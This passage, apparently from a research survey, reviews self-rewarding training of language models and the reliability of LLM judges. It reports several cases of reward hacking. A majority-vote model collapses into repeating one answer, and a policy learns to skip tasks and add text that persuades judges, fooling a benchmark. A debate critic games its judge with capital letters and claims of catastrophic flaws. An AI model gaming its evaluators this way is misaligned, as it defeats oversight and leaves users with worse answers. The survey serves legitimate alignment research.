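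The quality of the judge also matters. When an external judge, AutoJ-13B, replaced the model's own scores, plain self-rewarding reached a raw win rate of 28.94% on the 8B model, almost as high as the temporal method. But its length-controlled win rate was 19.59%, slightly below the result with self-scoring, so most of the improvement probably came from longer responses.

### A proof that repetition can help

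Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a theoretical defence of the method in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, which sets out to prove that repeated training can overcome a poor starting model. The reward in their analysis is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, rather than a judge's score, so the model learns to favour whatever it was already likely to write.

They measure the starting model by a number $\kappa_0$. For each prompt, take the probability $p$ of the model's single most likely answer, and average $1/p$ over all prompts. If $p$ is always 0.5, $\kappa_0$ is 2, and if $p$ is always 0.001, $\kappa_0$ is 1,000. A high value means that the model has no clear favourite. Fu and colleagues first show that one round of training can't reliably fix such a model in the hardest cases. After $T$ rounds with $n$ examples each, they prove the following bound, leaving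 out logarithmic factors:

$$\Pr\big[\,p_T\le 1-\delta\,\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\,\sqrt n},\qquad\text{where}\quad A=c^{-1/2}\quad\text{and}\quad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

Here $p_T$ is the probability that the final model assigns to its own favourite answer. The left side is the chance that, on a random prompt, $p_T$ is still below a threshold near 1 set by $\delta$. The starting model's $\kappa_0$ appears only in $B_T$, which shrinks exponentially as rounds are added, so a bad start affects the bound less with each round. $A$ stays the same.

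The result assumes that training could produce the ideal updated model and that each round finds the best fit to its data. It also assumes that the favourite answer always beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin, $\gamma$, and that its probability never drops below a minimum, $c$, on any prompt in any round.

Because that minimum also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ can never exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ is never larger than $A$. Extra rounds can therefore reduce $A + B_T$ by at most half, and a poor starting model still matters through $c$.

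For long answers, $c$ is also tiny. If every token (a word or part of a word) in a 200-token answer has probability 0.9, the whole answer has probability below one in a billion. With a few thousand examples per round, the bound then exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The bound could be more informative for very short answers.

The theorem gives conditions under which the loop stabilises, but it also doesn't guarantee agreement with human preferences. It concerns how confident the model is in its top answer, so a model that is certain of a wrong answer still satisfies it. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the early rounds are "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

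### Rewards for agreeing with oneself

The clearest case of a model settling on a bad answer comes from majority-vote training. The model answers the same question many times, and each answer earns a reward of 1 if its final result matches the most common one and 0 otherwise. This method uses no judge or preference pairs. It suits problems with short final answers, such as those in mathematics, where the most common answer is often right.

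Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way, with 32 attempts at each problem. When trained on two of the three problem sets, the model did about as well on separate test problems as one trained with the correct answers. On the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, it improved at a similar pace at first, peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, and then collapsed.

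The reward jumped just as accuracy fell. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. This is a simple form of reward hacking, since a model that repeats one answer produces answers that always match each other. It differs from a fading signal because the reward worked as specified and training maximised it.

Shafayat and colleagues suggest stopping training early, using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks. This works, but it brings back outside supervision. The original self-rewarding experiment similarly relied on Claude 2 to decide when to stop each round.

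This collapse shows that a rising self-assigned reward is poor evidence of progress. Judge-based training might not end the same way, because a judge that reads the question can at least mark down an irrelevant answer.

Majority votes are often wrong even before any collapse, which makes their early success puzzling. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, October 2026) explains it by looking at whole batches of problems instead of single ones. Each training step adds up the changes from many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. The effect of wrong votes depends on whether their errors point the same way. A hundred errors of equal size add up to a hundred times one error if they point the same way, but only about ten times one error if they are unrelated.

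To test this, they compared the average update under various faulty rewards with the update under correct labels, using the same answers from one small Qwen model. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means the faulty reward pushes the model away from the correct update. Sampling error can lift an estimate slightly above 1.

| Reward | Answers with the wrong reward | Cosine with the correct update |
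|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Correct labels, some flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| Correct labels, as many flipped by a length rule | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| Correct labels, more flipped by the same rule | 31.4% | −0.13 |
| Answer length alone | not applicable | −0.42 |

The length rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect ones as right. It did far more damage than the same number of random label flips because its errors favored shorter answers on every problem.

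Wilson and colleagues studied reinforcement learning on mathematics, so their findings may not carry over to DPO and judged answers. If they do, a small bias shared by all the labels, such as a preference for longer answers, would do more harm than random mistakes about nearly equal answers, which are the errors CREAM targets.

The account doesn't imply that improvement will last either. After 20 training steps, the accuracy of the model's majority answer on a standard mathematics test had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes, and to 84.5% with correct labels. Errors from successive steps also added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would. The runs were far too short to reach the point where Shafayat and colleagues saw collapse.

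Both studies trained only Qwen models, which may have made the method look more effective than it is. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that rewards derived from a model's own outputs generally improved Qwen's performance in mathematics and science, but not Llama's. It traced the difference to what the models had learned before reinforcement learning began. Further training on mathematical text and worked reasoning allowed a small Llama model to improve where it had previously failed.

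## Judges that favour their own answers and models that learn to please them

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It seems an obvious danger for self-rewarding training, in which a model grades only its own work. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that language models could recognise text they had written and tended to prefer it. But a strong model may also pick its own answers because they are better, and researchers have since tried to distinguish this from self-preference.

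### Measuring self-preference

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, compared each judge with a panel of three other models. They measured self-preference as the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate the panel gives those answers. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B's 52.3% of the time, while the panel preferred Qwen's 54.5% of the time, so Qwen had, if anything, underrated its own answers. Comparing Qwen's verdicts only with Llama's would have suggested self-preference, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time.

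Small models were much more biased. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points, and the 14-billion-parameter one by 2.1. A 32-billion-parameter model trained to reason before answering still overrated itself by 4.8 points. Differences of a few points are hard to interpret, though, because the panel agreed with human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons.

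Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, looked instead at answers of roughly equal quality. Two strong models scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their scores differed by no more than a quarter of a point out of ten. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included one of its own answers, seeing each pair in both orders. The researchers counted how often the model chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they subtracted how often it chose a designated answer both times when other models had written both answers.

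LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral, and more capable models were not reliably fairer.

The baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues suggest when they argue that it cancels out general preferences, such as one for long answers. It counts each pair twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so it is roughly half the rate at which the judge gives consistent verdicts, whatever the judge prefers. A judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. The cause of this apparent bias hardly matters for self-rewarding training, since a preference for features of its own writing can distort the labels whether or not the model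 recognises that writing as its own.

### When every candidate comes from the judge

Chen and colleagues treat a judge's score for an answer $y$ as its true quality $Q(y)$ plus a bias $b(y)$. The difference between two scores is then:

$$S(y_1)-S(y_2)=\big[Q(y_1)-Q(y_2)\big]+\big[b(y_1)-b(y_2)\big]$$

In self-rewarding training, the same model writes both answers and scores them. If it adds half a point to everything it writes, the ranking stays the same. A bias towards its own answers over other models' therefore cannot decide which answer is chosen, although inflated scores may cause more ties near the top of the scale.

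The judge's bias can change the ranking if it favours some of the model's own answers more than others. Suppose one answer has a true quality of 3.6 and another 3.4, but the second is closer to the model's usual style. If the judge adds 0.2 points to the first and 0.5 to the second, the worse answer wins 3.9 to 3.8. Training then makes the usual style more common.

Some evidence suggests that the bias depends on style. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both sides' answers in the same style, Llama-3.1-8B's self-preference fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. They didn't measure how the bias varies among answers from a single model, so its effect on self-rewarding training remains an inference.

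A more direct problem is that a model has the same blind spots when it judges answers as when it writes them. If it has wrongly learned that a medicine is safe for children, most of its answers will probably repeat the error, and it will probably mark them as correct. It could then reject an occasional answer that includes the right warning.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) reported an early case in which a model's scores for its own work drifted away from human scores. GPT-3.5 both judged and rewrote 23 college application essays over five rounds. Three people graded each version using the same rubric, without seeing the other versions. GPT-3.5's scores rose well above theirs, and the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4's scores were also inflated, but human ratings of its later drafts improved.

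Pan and colleagues suspect that the editor and the judge relied on the same shortcuts because they were the same model. But in a control where GPT-3.5 graded each essay separately, without the history of edits, its scores stayed close to the human ones. The gap between the two also became statistically insignificant when the editor and the judge saw different numbers of earlier drafts. So using the same model in both roles was not enough to cause the problem, which also depended on a shared conversation.

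A self-rewarding judge sees each answer separately, as in the control, which is mildly reassuring about a single round of grading. But the essay experiment involved no training, so it provides little evidence about repeated training, which changes the model as both answerer and judge.

### What policies learn from a judge

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Yale and Meta ran a much longer test of what happens when a model trains on a judge's scores. They used separate models for the policy and the judge, and kept the judge fixed while the policy trained. The study is therefore a test of LLM judges under prolonged optimisation, not of self-rewarding training.

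It used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the "gold-standard" judge. This judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce those scores. They then used the small judges' scores to train three policies with between 4 and 8 billion parameters each. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and training made the above-average ones more likely. Every so often, gpt-oss-120b graded the policy's answers to 1,000 new prompts. If the small judge's scores rose while those of gpt-oss-120b fell, the policy was reward hacking.

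Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers trained the main group of reasoning judges to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b, then refined them with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained others with reinforcement learning alone. In the table, an agreement of 100 would mean a judge always gave the same scores as gpt-oss-120b.

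| Small judge | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policy's final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.82 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each prompt | 89.72 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, imitated gpt-oss-120b | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning, imitated gpt-oss-120b | 89.34 | High |

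All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up reward hacking. Most of them eventually earned close to the maximum score from their own judge while gpt-oss-120b rated them lower and lower. A larger judge delayed the decline but didn't prevent it. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried.

Agreement on a fixed set of answers poorly predicted the results of training. The 14B judge without reasoning agreed with gpt-oss-120b more often than the 4B judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, yet gpt-oss-120b rated highly only the policies trained with the 4B judge. A fixed test contains ordinary answers, but training keeps pushing a policy towards answers that its judge overrates.

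The high scores in the last two rows were also misleading. The researchers read 100 answers from a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. The policy consistently avoided the task and added text designed to persuade the judge that this was the right response. Both the small judge and gpt-oss-120b gave such answers high marks. The instructions for gpt-oss-120b already included a warning about manipulation, and more specific warnings didn't help. The small judge had apparently picked up some of the larger model's weaknesses by imitating its reasoning, so a policy trained against the small judge could learn to fool both.

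The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the benchmark that Feuer and colleagues studied, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with a baseline's. The table gives style-adjusted win rates in per cent. "Pairwise" means that the small judge compared two answers during training instead of scoring each separately.

| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
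|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, single-answer reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 72.5 | 47.9 |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus came close to o3, one of the strongest models on the leaderboard, by misleading the judge. Adjusting for style didn't expose the deception. The other two policies did less well on the benchmark, so how well the trick transferred depended on the starting model.

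These results don't show that the original self-rewarding models had learned anything similar. Those models trained on about 11,000 preference pairs over two rounds, while Liu and colleagues' policies trained for up to 1,200 steps on more than a million scored answers. The scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then rose sharply. An experiment as short as the one in 2024 would probably have ended before a policy learned such a strategy, so its good results are weak evidence of what would happen in longer training.

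### Adding an opponent

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Brown-Cohen and Kenton of Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about LLM judges. They trained models to solve competition mathematics problems, using an LLM judge's verdict as the reward. They kept the correct answers out of this training and used them to check the judge's verdicts. In every setup they tried, a single policy learned to exploit the judge. The policy's accuracy rose briefly and then fell while the reward kept climbing.

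Their remedy adds a second model that criticises the proposed solution. The judge reads both sides and decides whether the solution is correct. The critic is rewarded for winning the argument, so it has an incentive to find mistakes. After training, the developers keep only the model that writes solutions.

With debate, accuracy levelled off at a higher peak instead of falling. Debate recovered about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy under the judge alone and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. For example, if those two figures were 60% and 80%, debate would reach about 69%.

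The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing in capital letters and claiming that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs that did not limit the length of its visible criticism. The limit prevented this, but it might also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. The study covered only mathematics, where solutions are either right or wrong, so debate may work less well for the open-ended requests that self-rewarding training was meant to handle.

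Brown-Cohen and Kenton suspect that strong optimisation will expose flaws in any fixed judge, however intelligent. A self-rewarding judge changes with every iteration, but the original method doesn't reward it for detecting when the policy has learned to exploit its flaws.

### Better judges from Weston's group

Weston's group has worked on making judges more accurate. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (2024) trains a judge without human preference labels. A language model alters an instruction and answers the altered version, producing a plausible answer to the wrong question. A direct answer to the original instruction should be better, so the researchers count it as the correct choice. The judge writes out its reasoning and verdict, and the researchers fine-tune it on the examples in which it chose correctly.

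*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Weston co-authored, uses the same kind of pairs but trains the judge through reinforcement learning. Of its 22,000 pairs, 17,000 came from ordinary user requests and 5,000 from mathematics problems, where the rejected answer was wrong. The judge earns a reward of 1 for choosing the better answer and 0 otherwise. It sees each pair in both orders.

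The training clearly improved some kinds of judgment. Starting from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it raised accuracy on pairs with objectively correct answers from 65.7% to 72.9%. On pairs that people had voted on, accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 66.3%. The 70B judge still changed its verdict in about a fifth of cases when the answers swapped places. In the ICLR conference version, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a 32B judge that outperformed o3 on some tests.

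Both methods address mistakes in judging, but neither trains the judge on answers that a policy has developed to deceive it. J1's main experiments tested the judge on fixed benchmarks and didn't train a policy on its scores. Liu and colleagues designed their study partly because earlier work on reasoning judges, including J1, had left open how well these judges work when a policy is trained on their scores.

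Weston's group took it up in March 2026, the same month as Liu and colleagues' study. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called RLLM. Weston is again an author, as is Weizhe Yuan, the first author of the original self-rewarding paper. RLLM trains a judge with the J1 recipe, but on answers from the policy that the judge will later grade. In the main setup, a 1.7-billion-parameter policy wrote 16 answers to each problem, gpt-oss-120b marked them right or wrong, and a 32-billion-parameter judge learned to predict the marks. The policy then trained on that judge's scores.

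They report that this worked better than a judge trained on another model's answers or untrained judges, including the larger gpt-oss-120b. This partly addresses the problem that a judge becomes less reliable as the policy's answers change. But the judge's training examples come from the initial policy, so they can't include tricks the policy learns later.

RLLM policies trained for up to 1,000 steps, much longer than the original self-rewarding models. Each step used far fewer answers than in Liu and colleagues' study, so even a full run had at most about a fifth as many scored answers. The mathematics and physics tests had known solutions, so a policy that had only learned to get high scores from its judge would have done badly on them. The tests of general instruction following, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, rely on LLM judges and would be less likely to reveal the problem.

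Another experiment in the same paper shows how much a slightly unreliable judge can harm training. A small model was trained with rewards from each of two verifiers, which are models that compare an answer with a known solution. One verifier matched human judgments on 82.7% of a set of difficult cases, and training with it lowered the small model's average test score from 13.3 to 9.5. The other, gpt-oss-120b, matched human judgments on 95.2% of the cases, and training with it raised the score to 31.8.

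RLLM also qualifies the idea of a virtuous circle. Aggarwal and colleagues allow the judge and the policy to start from the same model, which they call the self-rewarding case, and say they tested both this and starting from different models. But they found that training worked well only when the judge was considerably more capable than the policy, and their main results come from a judge almost 19 times the policy's size. A model that judges itself has no such advantage, unless judging an answer is much easier for it than writing one.

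### From self-improvement to working with people

Weston and Foerster's December 2025 paper on co-improvement changes the goal more than it addresses these criticisms. The original self-rewarding paper presented dependence on human feedback as a limit to overcome. Co-improvement, in which people and AI systems do research together, makes continued human involvement part of the aim.

People could catch some of the failures that automatic judges miss. Liu and colleagues recognised their policy's trick by reading its answers, while GPT-4.1 ranked the policy close to o3. But people can't read the million or more answers in a long training run, and developers would still need a way to reward an AI research partner for open-ended work. Weston's group has continued to use LLM judges for that purpose. RLLM, which has a self-rewarding option, appeared three months after the co-improvement paper.
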